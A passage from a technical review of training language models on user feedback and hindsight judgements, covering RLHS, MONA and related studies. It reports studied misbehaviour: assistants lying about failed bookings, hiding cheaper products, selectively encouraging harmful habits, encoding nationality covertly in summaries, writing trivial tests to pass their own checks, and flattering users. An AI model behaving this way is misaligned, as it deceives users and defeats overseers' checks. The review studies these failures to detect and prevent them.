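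The most useful baseline follows the same procedure, except that the model writes its new reply without seeing the correction or its first attempt. The first results column shows how often OpenAI's o3 preferred the trained model's reply to the original ChatGPT reply on held-out conversations from 100 users. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use standard prompts and another model judge.

| Training | User conversations | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
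|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use the correction | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Training on the corrections raised the first score by 19.5 points, but training without showing the model the text of the corrections still raised it by 13.8. On the two standard benchmarks, the text added about a point or less. The text seems to help most with tailoring replies to real users, as one would expect.

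Filtering mattered even more. Training raised the score on user conversations by 23.4 points with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. One filter used an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to remove revisions that scored below the original, and a second removed low-quality data. Some of the apparent learning from users may therefore be learning from the reward model.

In a study where ten people each judged 50 replies, participants preferred the trained model to the starting model 72.6% of the time. This is better evidence than o3's verdict, but the study didn't compare training on corrections with training on rewrites from scratch.

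Jin and colleagues also simulated users who point out mistakes in maths solutions, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". People had already marked the faulty steps, so the complaints pointed to real errors. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accurate complaints can therefore be useful even when they contain no solution, but real users' complaints are not always accurate.

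### Learning from the follow-up without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probabilities that a model gives each token of the old reply when its prompt does and does not include the user's next message. When included, that message is presented as a future user message, with an instruction to use it to guide the answer. The method uses no separate judge, hints or rewrites.

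The training signal comes from making the ordinary model behave more like the informed one. At one position in the reply, let p(v) be the ordinary probability of token v, and let q(v) be its probability when the model has also seen the follow-up. A standard measure of the difference between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Training treats q as fixed and changes p to make this smaller. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, their changes add up to 0, one term of the derivative disappears, and what remains is

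∇KL = −Σ p(v) ∇log p(v) · log [q(v) / p(v)].

To reduce the difference, training therefore raises the probability of tokens for which q is larger than p and lowers it where q is smaller. If the model wrote the reply itself, each token in it is a random draw from p, so using only the tokens it wrote gives the right update on average. The signal for a token is then

A = log p(token | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(token | x, earlier tokens).

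In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in the next table are invented to show how the signal would work.

| Token | Without the objection | With the objection | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
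| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Training barely changes the probability of "YES" but strongly discourages the comma, where the assistant should have stopped. The later words are penalized only slightly because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. After "YES, water is", even a model given the objection assigns "wet" a high probability. A single score of −1 for the whole reply would have discouraged the correct "YES" too.

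### What an unrelated follow-up should do

Suppose the user's next message is instead "What is 27 × 4?" If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, Bayes' rule would give

p(y | x, o) / p(y | x) = p(o | x, y) / p(o | x).

The right-hand side compares how likely the follow-up is after this reply with how likely it is after the replies the model usually gives. An unrelated question is equally likely after any reply, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The same reasoning applies to each token, so an unrelated follow-up should produce no signal anywhere in the reply.

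The follow-up "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely after a long answer than after a bare "YES". By Bayes' rule, a model that treated this objection purely as a clue to what the assistant had written would raise the probability of the long answer, and training would reinforce the fault. The method works only if the model takes the follow-up as guidance about what to write. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the signal matches the user's hidden satisfaction under idealized assumptions about users and models, but they don't claim that real models meet those assumptions.

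They plotted the signal for 24 conversations, some with relevant follow-ups and some with unrelated ones. It was close to zero for the unrelated ones, including the multiplication question after a request for an email. Occasionally it was slightly positive, as if a change of subject were mild approval. These small positive signals could accumulate, because about 55% of the follow-ups in WildChat are new requests by Jin and colleagues' classification.

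The paper does not report a training run with shuffled follow-ups, which would show whether those small signals matter. In the closest experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Many of these presumably contained changes of subject, though the sample also included useful feedback. The next table compares this with training the same model on an equal number of conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for containing feedback.

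| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on selected conversations improved scores on every benchmark. Training on random conversations produced smaller gains on three benchmarks and slight losses on the other two. Most of the differences are small, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval from the selected conversations but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts.

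GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these conversations, so the tokens were not sampled from the model being trained and the update is only approximate. Imitating those replies does not explain the improvement, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when the researchers trained it to copy them.

A change of subject is also the easiest kind of unrelated follow-up to handle. In version A of the train example, the user might write, "I missed the interview because a storm cancelled the 9:10." If the model reads this as a future message and uses it to guide its answer, it should avoid recommending the 9:10. That would make the signal for "9:10" strongly negative, although the recommendation was sound at 7:30. The published plots include no follow-up that is about the reply's subject but reports bad luck.

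### When the content of feedback made training worse

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports less encouraging results. The study took feedback from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people were mostly comparing chatbots. It used GPT-4o-mini to detect praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

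Praise was an unreliable signal. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. Some users praised the model for agreeing to a harmful request. The researchers therefore focused on negative feedback.

GPT-4o-mini wrote two new replies to each request that had led to a complaint, one based on the request alone and one based on the request, the old reply and the user's feedback. The researchers then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate one kind of reply or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time. MTBench consists of 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench uses longer requests from real users.

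| Model and source of conversations | MTBench, request only | MTBench, with feedback | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the feedback improved scores in three of the four MTBench comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered scores in all four comparisons and left Vicuna below its untrained score of 26.0. The figures are averages over five training runs, so the larger losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

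The paper offers two possible explanations. Targeted corrections may help only with easier questions, or training on feedback may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its replies worse when a request already spells out what the user wants, as WildBench requests tend to.

The second explanation fits how the researchers built the training data. For the earlier pasta recipe that should have been vegan, the training example would pair the original request, which doesn't mention veganism, with a vegan recipe, so the model would learn to add a restriction nobody asked for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only about half of negative feedback applies to every user with the same question, which suggests that such examples are common.

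The problem was visible in the replies before any training. In the LMSYS data, a reward model given only the original request scored the reply written with feedback above the one written without it in just 19% of comparisons. When the model was also given the feedback, the figure rose to 48%, so even then the corrected replies were no better than the others.

### What could reconcile the results

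The studies' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Jin and colleagues found that the text of the correction added almost nothing on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard beyond a baseline that already supplied fresh replies. Self-distillation raised scores on hard prompts by 1.5 points at best and lowered scores in other cases. Across these studies, the content of follow-ups helps at most slightly with difficult, fully specified requests. The larger gains appear on real users' conversations, simulated users' tastes and short questions.

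Filtering probably explains part of the remaining difference. The gains in Jin and colleagues' study mostly disappeared without filtering, and self-distillation also did better on selected conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* did not discard corrected replies that scored below the old ones. But the filters may be adding a reward model's preferences rather than removing errors in the feedback. Those preferences could improve the training data even if the follow-ups were useless.

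**The source of the new replies** also matters. Vicuna and Mistral learned from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, so training on its answers even to randomly chosen requests improved them a lot. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 56.2 after training on random WildChat conversations, well above any score it reached with feedback. Jin and colleagues' model rewrote its own replies without a stronger teacher, so the corrections could add more. Self-distillation needs a model that can interpret the follow-up, which may be why it worked more consistently for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B.

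The methods also differ in how they handle a user's personal tastes. Jin and colleagues put the persona in the prompt, so a model can learn to write vegan recipes for users whose history mentions veganism. A model trained to imitate corrected replies without a persona learns the same habit for all users. A fair test would be to add personas to the data from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and check whether the loss on WildBench shrinks.

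The studies used different judges, which makes their scores harder to compare. GPT-4 graded MTBench and WildBench, GPT-4 Turbo graded AlpacaEval for two of the studies, and o3 graded the user conversations after reading each user's history. A judge given the user's history should favour a model trained to serve that user's tastes, while a judge given only the request may mark the same reply down for adding things the user didn't ask for. If the judge model and the labelling model both favour a certain style, training on the labels can raise the score without making the replies more useful. Running all the trained models on one set of tasks, with checkable answers where possible, would remove some of this uncertainty.

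### Checking the labels separately from the trained model

A trained model's score is indirect evidence about the labels it learned from, so the next table separates these scores from direct checks of the labels.

| Study | Direct check of the hindsight labels | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenClaw-RL* | None | Fewer sessions to suit simulated users |
| *WILDREWARD* | Small manual inspections, without a kappa | Reward benchmarks and an improved assistant |
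| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | None in the main results | Model judges, benchmarks and ten people |
| *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* | Plots of the signal for 24 conversations | Benchmarks and simulated users |
| *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | Comparison with the researchers' own labels | Mostly better on MTBench, worse on WildBench |

Peng and colleagues inspected 200 follow-ups from their first sample and 100 finished examples, and reported little noise. They also checked 20 of the cases that might deserve relabelling as positive and agreed with 90%. These checks are useful but small, and mainly test how well the labels describe users' reactions, not whether the replies were good. Their test on 948 further conversations doesn't show whether the replies were good either, because the same pipeline produced its labels.

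The study with the least encouraging training results also has the most informative check of its labels. Two of its researchers agreed well on whether a message was positive feedback, negative feedback or not feedback (a kappa of 0.74). GPT-4o-mini did much worse when labelling every turn of a conversation. Only 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were feedback, and it found just 36% of the actual feedback. The disappointing training results may therefore partly reflect bad labels, and they don't show that accurate feedback would fail too.

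Estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains also differ between studies. Peng and colleagues' classifier labelled 17% of follow-ups as negative, while Jin and colleagues' classifier put 36% in a category for repeated attempts with feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports feedback in the second message of 30 out of 34 hand-labelled conversations. The categories differ and the last sample is tiny, but at least some of these labels would be wrong under any single definition.

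A rise in a trained model's score doesn't prove which labels are right, because the extra training, the filter or a stronger teacher might have caused it, as the baselines with fresh replies show. A benchmark can also miss a serious error that it doesn't test for. Peng and colleagues' 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3% of their data. Without the corrections, their 4-billion-parameter reward model did slightly better on chat (80.0% against 79.3%), but its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

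The corrections also made the model worse at preferring the helpful answer when a request was harmless, with accuracy falling from 97.0% without them to 72.0% with them. This suggests that a few hundred labels changed the model's general willingness to refuse. A direct check of label accuracy would not have revealed this, so a careful team needs both kinds of test.

### The ablations a careful team would run

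In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a method and train the model again. Three ablations would show whether the later evidence caused an improvement.

| Training data | What the judge or model receives | Conclusion if it works as well as the real follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled follow-ups | A follow-up from another conversation | The gain doesn't depend on what users wrote about these replies |
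| Prefix-only labels | No follow-up, but the same replies and question | The follow-ups add nothing the judge couldn't find by itself |
| Equal amounts of ordinary data | Randomly chosen conversations, with new replies from the same teacher | The gain comes from more training or a better teacher |

When follow-ups are shuffled, swapping complaints only with other complaints keeps the number of negative labels the same and tests whether the complaints' content matters. Shuffling all follow-ups freely also breaks the connection between good replies and thanks. In self-distillation, free shuffling should leave the signal near zero and the model almost unchanged. If the AlpacaEval score still rose by 2.6 points, the likely cause would be the instruction about a future message.

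None of the four methods comes with this test. The random hints in *OpenClaw-RL* were alternatives written for the same follow-up, so they still contained information about the reply. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a related control for agents that shop or do household tasks in simulations. The method measures how much each action's observed consequence changes the probability of the action's tokens, then gives more weight to turns with larger changes. These weights worked better than equal weights on all four measures. The control shuffled the weights between turns but kept each action's true consequence, so it tests whether it matters which turns get more weight, not whether the consequences contain useful information.

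A comparison with **prefix-only labels**, made without seeing the user's follow-up, would test whether the follow-ups were needed at all. For *WILDREWARD*, gpt-oss-120b could grade the same 186,000 replies without the follow-ups, and a second reward model could be trained on those grades. For Jin and colleagues' method, the model could criticize and revise its own reply without the follow-up. Their comparison with rewrites from scratch is similar, but the model did not see its first attempt, so the 5.7-point difference on user conversations could partly come from revising instead of starting again. In role-play and household simulations, Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that labels made with later evidence trained better models than prefix-only labels did, but neither experiment used real people's follow-ups.

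**Equal amounts of data** means equal numbers of examples, tokens, training steps and users. Peng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues found that data from many users trained a better model than the same amount from a few. A method that keeps only conversations with clear feedback may change the mix of users without anyone noticing. Kleine Buening and colleagues matched the number of conversations when they compared selected and random data, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* did the same for its different kinds of reply. In *OpenClaw-RL*, a matched comparison would give the hints-only version as many training examples as the version that uses votes.

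The team should apply the same filter to every version, since a reward model that removes bad examples from only one could account for the whole difference between their results. The team should also train each version several times, because an improvement of a point or two from a single run is hard to distinguish from luck.

Another experiment would test for the error in version A of the train example. The team would take replies that experts consider sound, add unrelated misfortunes to a known share of the follow-ups, and train the assistant on the result. A method that separates the reply from later bad luck should leave the assistant about as likely to give those replies as before. If the assistant becomes less likely to give them as the share of misfortunes grows, the method is teaching it to avoid good advice that happened to end badly.

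## When the trained model can influence the later evidence

A judge that is accurate on recorded conversations can still be a bad training target, because training changes the replies it has to judge. If the judge rewards replies that users thank the model for, the model learns to write more replies that get thanks, including some that are wrong.

Suppose a judge counts a reply as good whenever the user says thanks, and an assistant's records contain these 1,000 replies.

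| Kind of reply | Number | Share that users thank |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 95% |
| Plainly wrong | 90 | 5% |
| Wrong but reassuring | 10 | 100% |

The judge is right about 94% of the replies. It is always wrong about the reassuring kind, but these are only ten in a thousand, so they hardly affect its validation score. However, they earn the highest average reward. In a simple model of training where each round reproduces only the replies that users thanked, the ratio of reassuring to sound replies grows by about 5% per round, and reassuring replies outnumber sound ones after 88 rounds. The same judge is then wrong about more than half of the replies.

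*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Training on people's preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are more common among the starting model's high-reward replies than among its replies in general. In the example, reassuring replies make up 1% of all replies and 1.15% of the thanked ones, and even that small difference is enough for training to make them more common.

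A reward model can also predict reactions very well without being a good training target. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to an assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the real rates. The paper still recommends combining it with separate checks on facts, helpfulness and safety, because alone it would mainly reward a positive tone.

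### Rating a prediction or rating a result

*RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the timing of the rating. Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant's words influence that prediction. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for making people too optimistic. The paper proposes simulating what happens next and showing the evaluator the result before asking for a rating.

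Let s be the true state of the world, such as which televisions have which features, and let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things turn out for the user, who acts on z. The two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

immediate rating: E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight rating: E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate simulator

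A chatbot can raise the first average by falsely telling the user that a television has 8K resolution. The lie doesn't raise the second average, because the simulator's prompt leaves out the conversation. The chatbot can still affect what the user buys, but it can't affect what the simulator reports about that purchase, so it can't bias any errors the simulator makes in its own favour.

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the evaluator sees more of what follows. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, cutting the future off after N steps changes the comparison between two assistants by at most

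γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards a single step can give. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 times the range of one step's reward after 10 steps and 0.05 times after 50. The guarantee is therefore weak for a short window, and it assumes that the evaluator sees the true consequences within the window.

### The simulated shop

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer on three products, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each has a price and eight features, any of which the listing may leave unspecified. The chatbot has the full table, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about the products. The customer needs one particular feature and prefers a low price. At the end, the customer buys one of the products or none.

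Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to play the customer, simulate the outcome and compare the service in two shops. They trained a smaller chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. With immediate feedback, the customer chose between the shops straight after the conversations. With partial hindsight, the customer first learned something about the result, such as whether the purchase had the required feature. With full hindsight, which the paper calls "oracle" hindsight, the customer first learned everything about the result.

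True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains the chatbot on a fixed set of comparisons. PPO first trains a reward model, which then scores new replies that the chatbot generates throughout its training.

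| Training method | Feedback | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained with PPO on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings, yet at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, because only such a purchase scores below zero. PPO did more harm than DPO, which is expected if the chatbot was exploiting the ratings. Hindsight made the utility positive even when the much weaker chatbot model simulated the outcomes. But a utility of 0.18 is modest, since a customer who leaves without buying scores 0.

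In one failure under partial hindsight, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, priced at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option, so the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, and the partial hindsight didn't reveal the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight can encourage a chatbot to conceal such information. Full hindsight would expose the omission, and in their tests it also aligned ratings with utility, but few real customers learn that much about the products they didn't buy.

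### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots built from Llama-3-8B, whose replies were written in advance. Each person rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
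|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have revealed which chatbot was misleading people. The differences in the other three rows are large and statistically significant, but they come from only ten shopping scenarios, so treating the 200 participants as independent overstates the certainty that the result extends to other products. The purchases were also hypothetical, and the researchers made sure every buyer learned the truth.

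### Where the argument stops

The argument for RLHS relies on the simulated outcome being independent of what the assistant told the user. Later messages in a real conversation don't meet this condition, because the person writing them has read the reply.

Suppose in version B of the train example the assistant recommends the nonexistent 9:10 and adds that trains on this line often get cancelled without notice. The user waits, no train comes, and that evening they write, "Cancelled again, just as you said. Thanks for the warning." A simulator with the timetable would show that there was no 9:10. A hindsight judge given only the conversation would see a plausible excuse for the missing train and a grateful user, and the reply helped produce both.

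A user who stays misled may never complain. For example, someone who buys a 4K television believing it is 8K may not notice the difference. In more serious cases, the assistant's influence can grow over time. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize models for users' well-being, cites press reports of users who developed delusions while an assistant kept affirming them. Relatives who read the conversations said the assistant's supportive language had become part of the user's evidence. A longer window would not help a judge here, because each later message would confirm the earlier replies.

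Even with a truthful simulator, RLHS protects only against misleading claims about the outcome. In its experiments, the evaluator's score depends on the conversation as well as the outcome, so charm can still raise it.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how manipulative a model can become when it learns from feedback it can influence. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

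In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage them from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage those habits.

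The harm could also be selective. When only 2% of the users in the second setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background details and gave it only to them, while the other 98% got appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained assistant and the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. The second was to use GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which the judge was worse at detecting.

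A hindsight judge could catch the false booking once the user arrived without a ticket. It would have much more trouble with the user who stayed at home, because someone who never took the trip would not complain about it. The shopping study had the same gap, since people who bought nothing received no further information.

The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't measure how many real people would do so. It does show that a model can learn to identify such people through training, even if they are rare. The results also held for other models with up to 27 billion parameters, though all date from 2024. Later work gives little reason to expect an ordinary reward model to prevent the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes preferred replies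 with more potential to distort users' beliefs or decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder form of this problem when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the old version three days later.

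The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The problem got through testing because the tests measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

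This is the company's own early diagnosis, without figures. The company released several changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The ratings were also immediate reactions rather than verdicts from a hindsight judge, but a judge that scores replies by how pleased the user seems afterwards would create the same incentive. OpenAI's later study of production conversations uses users' mood only to find conversations worth checking, and Sheahan specifies that mood is not "a goal or optimization target".

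### Keeping outcomes out of the reward

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to RLHS. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model uses more than one step to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to use an early step to make later evaluations easier to pass. MONA trains each step only on its own reward,

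r_MONA = r_now + r_approval,

where r_now is any immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to look ahead, and must not use what actually happened after the step. The model then gains nothing now from setting up a future reward, unless the overseer already agrees that the step is a good idea.

The evidence comes from agents in artificial tasks, not from chat. In one task, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward for the program depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

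In another task, an agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while finances did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

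Farquhar and colleagues then changed MONA's approval. They had a frozen model finish the task from the agent's summary, and used the quality of that model's decision as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summary. Farquhar and colleagues give this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and argue that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on the plan's consequences.

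This is a fair challenge to RLHS, which also rewards the result of a fixed model acting on the chatbot's words. But the loan task's outcome score was wrong by design, because it rewarded a use of nationality that the researchers wanted to prevent. True utility in the shop is much closer to what the customer wants, so the chatbot should steer the customer towards it. The challenge is stronger when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome, as in the dishwasher case, where the chatbot benefited from what partial hindsight left out.

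### What each method gives up

| | RLHS | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A rating given after a simulated outcome | An overseer's forecast, given before any outcome |
| Protects against | Replies that seem good only until the result is known | Plans over several steps that the overseer would not approve |
| Leaves open | Harm that the simulation doesn't show, and steps that steer what follows | A single reply that deceives or flatters the overseer |
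| Gives up | Independence from the consequences of the model's own actions | Lessons from outcomes that the overseer failed to predict |

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy within a single reply, the fault that RLHS addresses. They propose making each step short enough for an overseer to evaluate, and using other methods to improve the overseer's judgement. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is a move in the board game Go by the program AlphaGo that baffled experts until it helped win the game. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead of MONA.

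MONA has a drawback for chat, as the spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data shows. The reply that supplied the macro loses reward only if the overseer foresees the danger. RLHS doesn't require this foresight, but its simulator has to run the macro on realistic data.

One compromise would be to reward the new model with the prefix-only scorer described earlier, trained on an older assistant's conversations and then frozen. The reward would not depend on what the new model's users do next, though the scorer would keep any bias toward flattery in the old labels. Retraining the scorer on the new model's conversations would let the new model influence its own reward again.

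### Checks during training

At regular points in training, the team has the current model answer the same set of requests. A prefix-only judge grades the replies using the sources and tool results that the assistant had, and the team compares these scores with the hindsight scores. The prefix-only judge would catch the false booking because the tool's error message appeared before the assistant replied. If the hindsight score rises from 6 to 8 while the prefix-only score falls from 6 to 5, the model may have learned to influence the later evidence.

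The two scores can also diverge for a good reason, such as when the model starts adding backups that the prefix-only judge rates as unnecessary, so experts should read the conversations where the scores differ most. The prefix-only score must not be part of the reward, or the model may learn to score well with that judge too, as the booking assistant did with the judge that filtered its training data. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics.

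**Delayed ratings from users** are worth collecting because, in the shopping study, only the second rating separated the two chatbots. BITE, the browser extension described earlier, is one way to prompt for them. The team should ask a random sample of users after a fixed delay, and tell them any relevant facts they may not have discovered.

If ratings vary as much as they did in the shopping study, about 30 users per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in average rating, and about 700 would give the same chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference. But average ratings are a poor way to find harm to a small share of users. If a new model lowers ratings by two points for only 2% of its users, the average falls by 0.04 points, and detecting that would take about 18,000 users per model.

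**Audits of the highest-scoring conversations.** Training pushes the model towards whatever earns the most reward, so the judge's most damaging mistakes are likely to be among its highest scores. People should read a sample of the highest-scoring conversations alongside a random sample, reading each one first without the user's later messages, as in the validation protocol. The conversations need to come from the training data, a point Williams and colleagues stress because general tests missed the behaviour their models had learned.

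A random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four from a group that makes up 2% of users. Auditors should therefore also sample separately from different kinds of user and request. They can send the model the same request twice, changing only the description of the user, and check whether its advice is worse for someone who seems easier to influence.

The team should decide before training begins which results would lead them to stop it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model update despite testers' doubts because its metrics looked good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when its user tests look good.
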